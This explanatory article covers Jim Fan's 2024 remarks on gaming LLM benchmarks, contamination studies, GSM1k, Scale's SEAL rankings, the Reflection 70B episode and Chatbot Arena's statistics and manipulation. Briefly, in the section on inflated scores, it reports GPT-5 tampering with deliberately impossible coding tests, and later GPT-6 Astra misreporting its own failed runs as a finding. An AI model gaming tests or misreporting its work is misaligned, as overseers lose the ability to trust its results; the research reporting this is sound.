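# Jim Fan on language-model benchmarks and arena-style evaluation

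## Who Jim Fan is and what he said about testing language models

Jim Fan is an artificial intelligence researcher who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, the American chip company. In 2024 he posted on the social network X about how to tell which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are best. He thought the standard academic tests had become too easy to game. He advised readers to look instead at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and at tests whose questions an independent party keeps secret.

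Fan's title at the time was senior research scientist, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI models are getting better at grade school math*. Journalists and newsletter writers quoted a few phrases from his posts and paraphrased the rest, and most readers know his opinions through these summaries.

### Fixed tests and blind votes

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually public. Fan writes about three in particular. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers general knowledge, and HumanEval covers coding. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A developer runs its model on the questions and publishes the percentage it answers correctly, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

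Once test questions are published, they may end up in the text that language models learn from, much of which comes from the internet. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) define this problem, called contamination, as the leaking of test samples "or their close variants" into training data. A contaminated model can get a question right because the question was in its training data. Close variants are harder to detect because a search for copied text can miss them. *Catch me if you can!* (2023), from LMSYS, a research group that began at Berkeley, describes a fairly small model that matched GPT-4 on major benchmarks after training on reworded test questions. OpenAI's method for detecting contamination did not flag the model.

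A test can also become saturated without any leak, when the top models all score so high that their scores barely distinguish them. By April 2024 the top models were getting more than 95% of GSM8K right. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, is now saturated too. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) lists the three best models at 92.38%, 91.59% and 91.50%, and the company no longer runs the test on new releases.

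Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS opened in May 2023, ranks language models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), describes "anonymous randomized battles" between models. A visitor types any question, reads two answers and votes for the better one, and only then does the site reveal which models wrote them. LMSYS uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A later paper by the site's builders, also called *Chatbot Arena*, explains that they wanted live questions because fixed test sets become contaminated over time and because nobody can write down a definitive right answer for many complex tasks.

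### What Fan wrote in the spring of 2024

The earliest of these remarks concerns Claude 3, a family of models that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected reactions to the release in *On Claude 3.0* and listed Fan among the admirers. Mowshowitz reported that Fan was especially impressed by the results on tests of expert knowledge in particular fields and by Anthropic's progress on refusals, including its analysis of them.

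Earlier Claude models often refused harmless requests. Karina Nguyen of Anthropic, whom Zvi quotes, said that the refusal rate on one public test had fallen from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9%. AINews' *Claude 3 just destroyed GPT 4 (see for yourself)* (2024) praised Anthropic for drawing attention to expert tests in finance, medicine and philosophy instead of MMLU and HumanEval. That comment is the newsletter's own, though Fan's praise seems to express a similar view.

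Fan's praise, at least as Zvi summarised it, did not warn that Anthropic had tested its own model and chosen which results to publish. Zvi was more guarded, noting that the company had published no matching chart for the opposite error, in which a model complies with a request it should have refused.

Two months later, Fan responded to a paper by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They had written GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and some models did noticeably worse on it. "Academic benchmarks are losing their potency," Fan wrote on 2 May 2024, in a post whose opening Tom's Guide reproduced. He named three kinds of evaluation that he thought would matter from then on. The first was a "privately held test set but publicly reported scores, by a trusted 3rd party" with no language model of its own to promote, and his example was GSM1k.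 The other two are available only in the magazine's paraphrase: public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, and private tests that a company puts together for its own uses.

In all three cases, a developer has trouble preparing for the exact questions. Scale AI withholds them, Arena visitors make them up on the spot, and a company testing models for its own use has no reason to publish them. The tests serve different people, though. A hospital's private test of how well models summarise its records may be the best possible guide for that hospital, but it is no use to an outsider trying to follow the field.

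Later evidence has supported Fan's opening remark about academic tests. Two years after he made it, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "clearly saturated", along with many older tests in science, mathematics and coding. GPQA had taken unusually long to reach that point.

Fan's best-known line on the subject is "You can't game democracy," which he said of Chatbot Arena. Nathan Lambert (2024), who works on fine-tuning language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, quoted it in *ChatBotArena* on 8 May. Lambert does not date the remark, but it may come from the post of 2 May. The idea is that with no list of questions to memorise and no names to sway the voters, a developer who wants to climb the ranking has to produce answers that many strangers prefer.

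### Lambert's reply

Lambert thought the line "mostly true", but objected that many developers have no reason to care about Arena votes. Arena visitors judge a general-purpose chatbot on whatever they happen to type. A company whose product is a chatbot needs to know how it does on such prompts, and the Arena offers it something it can't get alone. OpenAI can run trials between its own models on its own users, but those users can easily switch to a competitor. A company that uses a language model as one component among many learns much less from the ranking. Lambert wrote that the Arena should matter to OpenAI so far as ChatGPT is its long-term business, and shouldn't if its future lies in selling to other companies.

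He also doubted that a developer could learn much from its rank. Arena gives the developer a position in a table, perhaps a few times a year, with little indication of what the model did badly. Nobody selects the voters, and their only instruction is to pick the better answer. In the material LMSYS had released, Lambert found visitors asking the models what they were, someone who moved from the ethics of quotas for women managers straight to pineapple on pizza, and someone who wanted to interview the model as though it were a grocery store in Washington. Developers who pay for such comparisons write long instructions for the people making them, and by Lambert's rule of thumb they still throw out about a third of the data when they first set up the process.

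Scale AI, one of the firms that sell such comparisons, meets Fan's standard for a neutral tester because it has no model to promote. However, its customers include the kind of company whose models it tests.

Fan and Lambert had similar views on what a business should do. Fan's list of 2 May included tests that a company builds for its own uses. Lambert's "gold standard" was A/B testing, in which a company serves two versions of a model to different users of its product and compares the results. The slogan is harder to defend than the list. Lambert mentions that critics had accused Meta of gaming the Arena with a Llama model whose personality people liked better, and that Google's Gemini had faced a similar charge. He found the complaint about Meta funny, since giving people what they like is Meta's business. He also thought that among models of about GPT-4's level, style affected the results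 more than differences between the models did. If he was right, a developer could gain votes by making its model more charming but no more capable. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the vote is supposed to measure. The charming model wins fairly if the vote measures what people enjoy, but the ranking then misleads readers who take it as a guide to ability.

### Reflection 70B and the September post

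On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing startup HyperWrite (also known as OthersideAI), announced the model Reflection 70B. He had made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta lets anyone download. He called it the world's top open-source model and said it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", as quoted in Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. GPT-4o was then one of OpenAI's best models. Shumer credited a method he called reflection tuning, which trains a model to draft an answer, look for errors and correct them before finishing. In one demonstration the model first counted two letters r in "strawberry", then corrected the count to three.

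OthersideAI supported the claim with a contamination check that compared its training data with the test questions, using a tool from LMSYS, the group behind the Arena, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

Outside testers then ran the model themselves. The comparison firm Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than the Llama model Shumer had started from. Shumer replied that an error in uploading the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had made the public version a mixture of several models. He gave a few people access to a private version. Artificial Analysis got better results with it but couldn't confirm which model it was testing. A new public upload again performed worse than the private version, and users found signs that Shumer's service was sometimes passing their questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet,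 an Anthropic model. By 9 September VentureBeat (2024) had added a note above its enthusiastic launch story saying that outside evaluations had failed to reproduce the scores and that people on X were accusing Shumer of fraud. Shumer apologised the next day, writing "I got ahead of myself."

Fan posted about gaming benchmarks while this was happening. The Decoder reported on 10 September that the post was "presumably" a response to Reflection 70B, but the connection is uncertain. In the site's paraphrase, Fan said that manipulating MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval was easy enough to set as student homework. A developer could train a model on reworded test questions, or on newly generated ones that resembled them, and could raise scores further by using more computing power while the model answered. He therefore considered the three benchmarks unreliable and recommended Chatbot Arena, or private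 tests from third parties such as Scale AI.

AINews (2024) gives much the same account in its digest for 9 and 10 September, which a language model compiled from posts on X. In this account, Fan recommends Arena scores and private evaluations by trusted third parties. Neither report mentions the third item on his list from May, the tests that companies build for their own uses, though either Fan or the summaries may have left it out. That item best answered Lambert, who kept using the Arena as a rough guide. On 19 September, in *Artifacts Log 4*, Lambert (2024) still called it the place to go, "despite its flaws", for a sense of how models would handle easier real-life tasks.

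In early October, Sahil Chaudhary offered an explanation for Reflection 70B's scores. His company, Glaive, in which Shumer had a small investment, had supplied the model's synthetic training data. Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code that mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some results, mainly in mathematics. A later VentureBeat (2024) story gives both sets of figures.

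| Benchmark | Subject | Claimed in September | Corrected in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | coding | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | harder mathematics problems | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", but planned to keep working on the method. Chaudhary apologised for the launch, released the weights, training data and code, reported no significant overlap between the training data and the tests, and denied that the service had ever used Claude. Not everyone believed him. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had hosted the model, pointed out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores, although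 his own figures showed that at least four had changed. A Reddit user noted that a month was long enough to train a new model to match Chaudhary's account.

Whichever version is true, the episode is an odd example of what Fan's post described. Fan wrote about developers who train on disguised test questions, but Chaudhary blamed faulty scoring, and the project was accused of using another company's model to answer the questions. Outsiders found the problem by running the model themselves and failing to get the advertised results, without needing secret questions or a public vote. That supports Fan's insistence on an independent tester more than his preference for hidden questions, which would not have helped Artificial Analysis work out whose model was behind the private service.

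## How public test scores get inflated, and whether hidden tests prevent it

Some of the methods that Fan listed in September 2024 are more dishonest than others. A developer that knowingly trains a model on reworded test questions is cheating, because the model has in effect seen the answers. Training on new questions of the same type is closer to how students practice with past exams. Using more computing power on each answer isn't cheating, but the comparison is unfair if rival models had less.

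### Reworded questions

The LMSYS experiment in which a small model matched GPT-4 shows how much a developer can raise a score by training on reworded test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong language model paraphrase the questions in MMLU, and asked for another version whenever a standard contamination check caught one. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on the full set of paraphrases 16 times. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and the same method raised its GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3%. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised its MMLU score to 80.9%.

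Those models are long out of date, and the experiment matters now mainly for what it showed about contamination checks. Developers usually looked for test text copied into the training data. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Suppose a test includes the question "A bakery sells 12 loaves an hour and is open for 7 hours. Each loaf costs $3. How much money does it take in a day?" The answer is $252. Suppose the training data contains a reworded version: "Over a seven-hour day, a baker gets through a dozen loaves every hour at $3 apiece. What are the day's takings?" The two share no more than a word or two in a row, so a search for copied text would miss the match. But a model that has memorised the answer to one has a good chance of getting the other right.

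The same researchers built the LLM decontaminator, a tool that looks for shared meaning in two steps. First, a program converts every question into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and picks out the training items closest to the test question. In this example, the closest three might be the question about the baker's takings, one about a shop that sells 9 cakes an hour for 6 hours at $4 each, and one about a farmer selling eggs. Then a strong model such as GPT-4 judges whether each item is a rewording of the test question. It should answer "true" for the baker and "false" for the other two.

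The embedding search would struggle on its own, since a similarity threshold loose enough to catch a reworded question may also catch a different question that resembles it. LMSYS tried several methods on 200 pairs of MMLU questions, half reworded and half random. Only the two-step method raised no false alarms, and it had the best overall score.

The tool needs the training data, so an outsider can't use it on a model whose developer keeps that data secret. It is more useful to a developer that wants to clean its own data. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a collection of coding exercises that OpenAI's models had generated. Probably nobody put them there on purpose, so a contaminated score isn't proof that anyone cheated, though it is still misleading.

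### Practice questions and unequal conditions

The cake question is an example of the newly generated material Fan mentioned. Its answer is $216, so memorising it doesn't help a model answer the question about loaves. A developer could generate thousands of such questions, and a model trained on them may really get better at shop arithmetic. This is hard to call cheating unless the developer uses the test questions as templates. But readers who take a GSM8K score as a measure of mathematical ability will overestimate a model that has practised this style of question far more than other styles.

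A developer can also raise a score with extra computation, by letting the model reason longer or by having it answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer. But customers who pay for the extra computation get the same benefit. The comparison becomes unfair when a table lists that score beside a rival's single-attempt score.

The software that connects a model to a test can matter as much. EconoTimes (2026) reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, but only the lower one is comparable with other models' results on the standard software.

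Models can now inflate their scores in ways that Fan didn't list. Many can search the web during a test and may find the answers there. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter cites work by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores fell by 15% after the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. He also describes coding tests that Zhong and colleagues deliberately made impossible, for example by requiring a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. A model can pass these only by tampering with the test, and GPT-5 did so in 76% of cases.

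### What GSM1k found

The hidden test that Fan recommended addresses the problem of memorised questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of problems like those in GSM8K, without help from a language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for solutions with a set number of steps. Someone else then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a further audit and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K. The payments came to about $180,000.

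The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two old models, trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k has therefore probably gained from something specific to GSM8K.

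Fan's post of 2 May 2024 came out before the paper was revised. These figures are from the revised version, which includes tests run as late as July 2024.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
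| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, but Mistral Large did not. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for its largest model alone. They lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model can do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions.

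Memorisation seems to account for only part of the drops. The researchers measured how readily each model would generate the text of the GSM8K questions, a rough sign of whether it had seen them. This measure had a correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd, a specialised mathematics model, scored 7.2 points lower despite showing little sign of having seen the test. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about solution steps, which may have passed on GSM8K's patterns of reasoning without its questions. The training Fan described, on material that resembles the test, could have a similar effect.

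GSM1k supports Fan's complaint less strongly than it first appears to. Anyone choosing among the best models in spring 2024 could have trusted their GSM8K scores to within a point or two. Contamination mattered much more for smaller models, including some lesser-known ones that had topped a public leaderboard.

The grading method could change a score by more than any of these drops. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.4% on GSM1k, partly because a program looked for the answer in a fixed format and Claude's answers tended to be conversational. The same model scored 95.2% on Scale AI's *Math* ranking, which also uses GSM1k, but where people picked out the final answers by hand.

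### SEAL and the neutrality of the tester

The mathematics ranking was one of the leaderboards that Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) launched on 29 May 2024, four weeks after Fan's post. The others covered coding, following instructions and working in several languages. Scale has experts write the questions from scratch and judge the responses, and it keeps most of the questions secret. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale promised datasets that "can't be gamed".

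It is difficult to keep a question secret from the company whose model has to answer it. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, Scale must send the questions there. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Candidates forget most of what they read, but a developer can log every question and perhaps train on it later.

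Scale normally ranks a model only if its developer is encountering the questions for the first time. It may make an exception for a major launch, and then greys out the entry. The mathematics ranking must have relied on exceptions, because it lists versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro from April, May and August 2024, and the GSM1k researchers had sent their questions to Google's model by July. Gemini's score rose from 90.5% to 94.7% over the three versions. The model probably did improve, but an outsider can't rule out that Google's earlier exposure to the questions raised the score.

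Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, examine Scale's conflict of interest in selling training data to companies it ranks, such as OpenAI and Cohere. They worry that such an evaluator has a reason to choose questions that suit its clients, and that the questions may resemble the training data it sold them even if everyone acts in good faith. The same people may also write training examples and later grade models, and could then prefer models that answer the way they do.

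Bansal and Maini used language models in place of people to simulate the overlap in graders. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies on 805 new prompts. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy only 49.3% of the time. On a scale like the Arena's, changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude lowered the score of the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers from 1003 to 959, a larger difference than some leads that developers publicize.

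This shows only that the bias is possible, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see it in SEAL's actual rankings. Language models tend to favour their own writing, perhaps more than human graders favour theirs. The bias should matter much less in school mathematics, where the answer is a number, than in rankings that depend on a grader's judgement. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests.

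Truong and colleagues raise a separate objection, that outsiders can't rerun a secret test or check it for mistakes. Mistakes are common, as about a third of the draft problems for GSM1k failed to get past the second solver. With a secret test, readers have to trust that the company caught the rest. Truong and colleagues would keep the questions private but publish what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it is valid. Scale did part of this by describing its methods and releasing 50 of the GSM1k problems. Open publication doesn't guarantee good documentation. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

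Scale's claim to neutrality became much weaker in June 2025, when Meta bought a 49% stake in the company and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale still met Fan's condition of having no language model of its own, but its new part-owner had one. The deal can't have affected the GSM1k results, which are older, and it doesn't prove that Scale has favoured Meta since. But a reader who wanted a neutral referee in Fan's sense would need another source for any ranking that includes Meta's models.

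### Hidden tests also wear out

Keeping questions secret does not stop a test from becoming too easy. Most of the questions behind Scale's mathematics ranking were still secret when Scale retired it in January 2025. The top five models were within 1.5 points of each other, and each score had a margin of error of more than a point.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the same pattern across 60 language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. It is close to 1 when the top scores are too close to separate, and close to 0 when the differences are clear. They found high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

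The figure of 29 is best read as a rough estimate because it depends on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. Large tests normally give precise scores, but Akhtar and colleagues reduced this advantage by using the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. With the square root, the calculation treats the test as having 100 questions, so the uncertainty is about 4 points, the index is 0.78 and the test counts as saturated. With all 10,000, the uncertainty is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When the researchers checked the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands.

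Even so, the study supports Fan's remark that academic benchmarks were losing their potency. It provides much less evidence about whether they are easy to game, because the leading models' scores can converge whether the models cheat or improve. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private tests and concluded that hiding the questions doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from hiding the questions.

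Tests assembled by experts seemed more durable than crowdsourced tests of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, could still distinguish between the best models after long use. But the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average, and older tests tended to be more saturated, so age may explain part of the difference. The clearest pattern was that newer tests and tests with more questions were less saturated.

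### A company's own work as a test

Epoch AI has used its own work to build the kind of in-house test that Fan listed in May 2024. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In the October round of 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

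A score of 65% was still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An exam with an answer key would be unlikely to reveal that mistake. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

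In October the work tasks and the ordinary benchmarks roughly agreed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. But a high place on the index didn't mean that a model could do the work. Epoch ran another round in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which topped the index.

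With so few tasks, a few results can shift the average a lot, and the tasks reflect what one research group needs. The newsletter SemiAnalysis released a broader test of professional work, GDPx, in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software engineering. A law firm might reasonably give GDPx more weight than Epoch's results, but it would learn more by trying both models on its own files.

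## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking, and how the ranking was gamed

A law firm can try models on its own files, but a reader without such a test has to rely on someone else's ranking. By 2025, most journalists and AI companies quoted Chatbot Arena's ranking. The project was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, which is also the name of the company that now runs it.

### From votes to scores

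A visitor who can't choose between two anonymous answers may keep chatting with both models, call it a tie, or mark both as bad. LMSYS filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name, because those votes may not be blind. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

A plain win percentage would favour a model that had mostly met weak opponents. LMSYS instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one number for its strength. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their numbers. On the Arena's scale, a model that is d points ahead of its opponent wins with probability

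1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 5-point lead should win about 51% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so two models can be ranked against each other even if voters never compared them directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C about 76% of the time.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard can be small, as they were on 17 April 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, preserves that day's top rankings in *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*.

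| Model | Arena score | 95% confidence interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 1439 | 1434–1446 | 9,013 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March version) | 1407 | 1401–1413 | 8,261 |
| Grok 3 (preview) | 1402 | 1399–1407 | 14,849 |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 1398 | 1392–1403 | 14,520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 1392 | 1379–1402 | 3,325 |

ChatGPT-4o was 5 points ahead of Grok 3, so a matchup between them would be close to a coin toss. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger lead over ChatGPT-4o but would still have lost to it about 45 times in 100. Arena now gives each model a "rank spread" as well as a rank, which is the range of places it could hold given all the models' margins of error. On these figures, ChatGPT-4o's spread would run from second place to at least fifth.

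Fresh prompts are the strongest argument for Fan's claim that "you can't game democracy". LMSYS trained a model on paraphrased MMLU questions, but a developer can't do the same with next month's Arena prompts. Even if a prompt came up twice, it would have no answer key to memorise.

However, some prompts repeat. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 197,217 conversations that the Arena had sent to models from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the prompts by about a fifth in an average month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with plenty of recent Arena data has therefore likely seen some of the prompts its next model will be tested on.

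### Voters reward style

Lambert suspected in May 2024 that style was influencing the votes. LMSYS (2024) confirmed this on 28 August, about a week before the launch of Reflection 70B, and published a correction called style control.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang treat style almost as if it were another competitor. For each battle, they record which answer was longer and which had more headings, bold text and lists. They then estimate a strength for each of these features as well as for each model. Suppose a model wins 64% of its battles against a rival, which would normally put it 100 points ahead, but its answers are much longer. If that much extra length is worth 50 points, as estimated from all the votes, the model's lead shrinks to 50.

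They measure length differences relative to the total length of the two answers. Twenty extra tokens (pieces of words) hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts.

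Style control can also overcorrect. A model that shows its reasoning on a mathematics problem will write more and may be right more often, and the correction could attribute some of that success to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Style control also misses any appealing feature of style that it doesn't measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emoji and emotional tone after newer models became more expressive.

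### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised a high rank on the Arena. A different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had earned that rank, and the public couldn't download it. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which doesn't name the company, this version entered the leaderboard in second place.

The Arena's organisers responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. They wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its battles for inspection, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules. The downloadable version was in 35th place when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the subject with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

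In the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg told Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He said the released version had no such tuning and that many benchmarks were "quite easily gameable".

He had an interest in playing down a ranking on which his released model had done badly. But he was describing something his own company had done, which makes it hard to keep believing the slogan in its simple form. As far as anyone knows, the votes were real. Meta had made a model that the voters liked, and readers took its rank as information about another model.

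Zuckerberg's comments also weaken Lambert's defence of Meta, that pleasing people is its business, because Arena voters and Meta's customers apparently like different things. Zuckerberg said that optimising too much for rankings like the Arena's had "led us astray" and had not produced the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant.

### Choosing the best of 27

Three weeks after the Maverick launch, Singh and colleagues published their study of the Arena, based on two million battles and 243 models. They had a stake in the results, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard and they began the work after noticing that one of its models appeared in few battles.

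Singh and colleagues' most serious charge concerned private testing, in which the Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and withdraw any they didn't want to publish. They collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. From the answers, they attributed 27 models to Meta, all from the weeks before Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are estimates because a model can name the wrong maker.

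Testing many variants can raise a company's published score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose a company tests 27 variants that all have a true score of 1300, and their measured scores have a standard error of 10 points. About two thirds of the measured scores will fall between 1290 and 1310. The highest will be about 1320 on average, so a company that publishes only that one gains about 20 points by luck. With two variants, the gain would be about 6 points.

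A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new entry. Judging by the margin for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the table above, that error corresponds to a little over 1,100 votes, and the Arena can list a model after 1,000.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was noise. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher score still benefits from the noise.

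Arena's objection to the size of the claimed effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their detailed account. Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much the researchers chose to let the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method in the example above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure seems reasonable.

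Arena also argued that the bias disappears as people keep voting after release. This is true of bias that comes from luck. If the variant at 1320 earned that score from 1,100 votes, it should fall to about 1310 after 1,100 new votes and about 1302 after 9,900. But the developer announces the model and journalists report its rank early, while the score is still inflated.

New votes don't remove the advantage if voters do prefer some variants to others. If the variants' true scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, the best of 27 will be about 30 points above average and will keep that lead as votes come in. A competitor that enters one model can't choose among variants this way. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether readers benefit depends on why voters preferred the chosen variant, and after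 Maverick it would be rash to assume they preferred it for its ability.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought the organisers' first replies on X had avoided this point. They had written that they "only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison objected that this let a developer try dozens of models without the bad results being published. He wanted a footnote beside each top model showing how many variants its maker had tested and how they had all scored. In a longer reply, Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional but didn't offer to publish the discarded ones.

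The two sides also disagreed about who knew that private testing was possible. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that the organisers had told only certain companies. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. A small lab could easily have read the earlier version without realising that it could test more than one.

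### Who gets the votes and the data

Popular companies' models also appeared more often. Singh and colleagues found that single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest share they saw for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its calculation also corrects for unequal appearances, so a model doesn't gain points just because it is shown more often.

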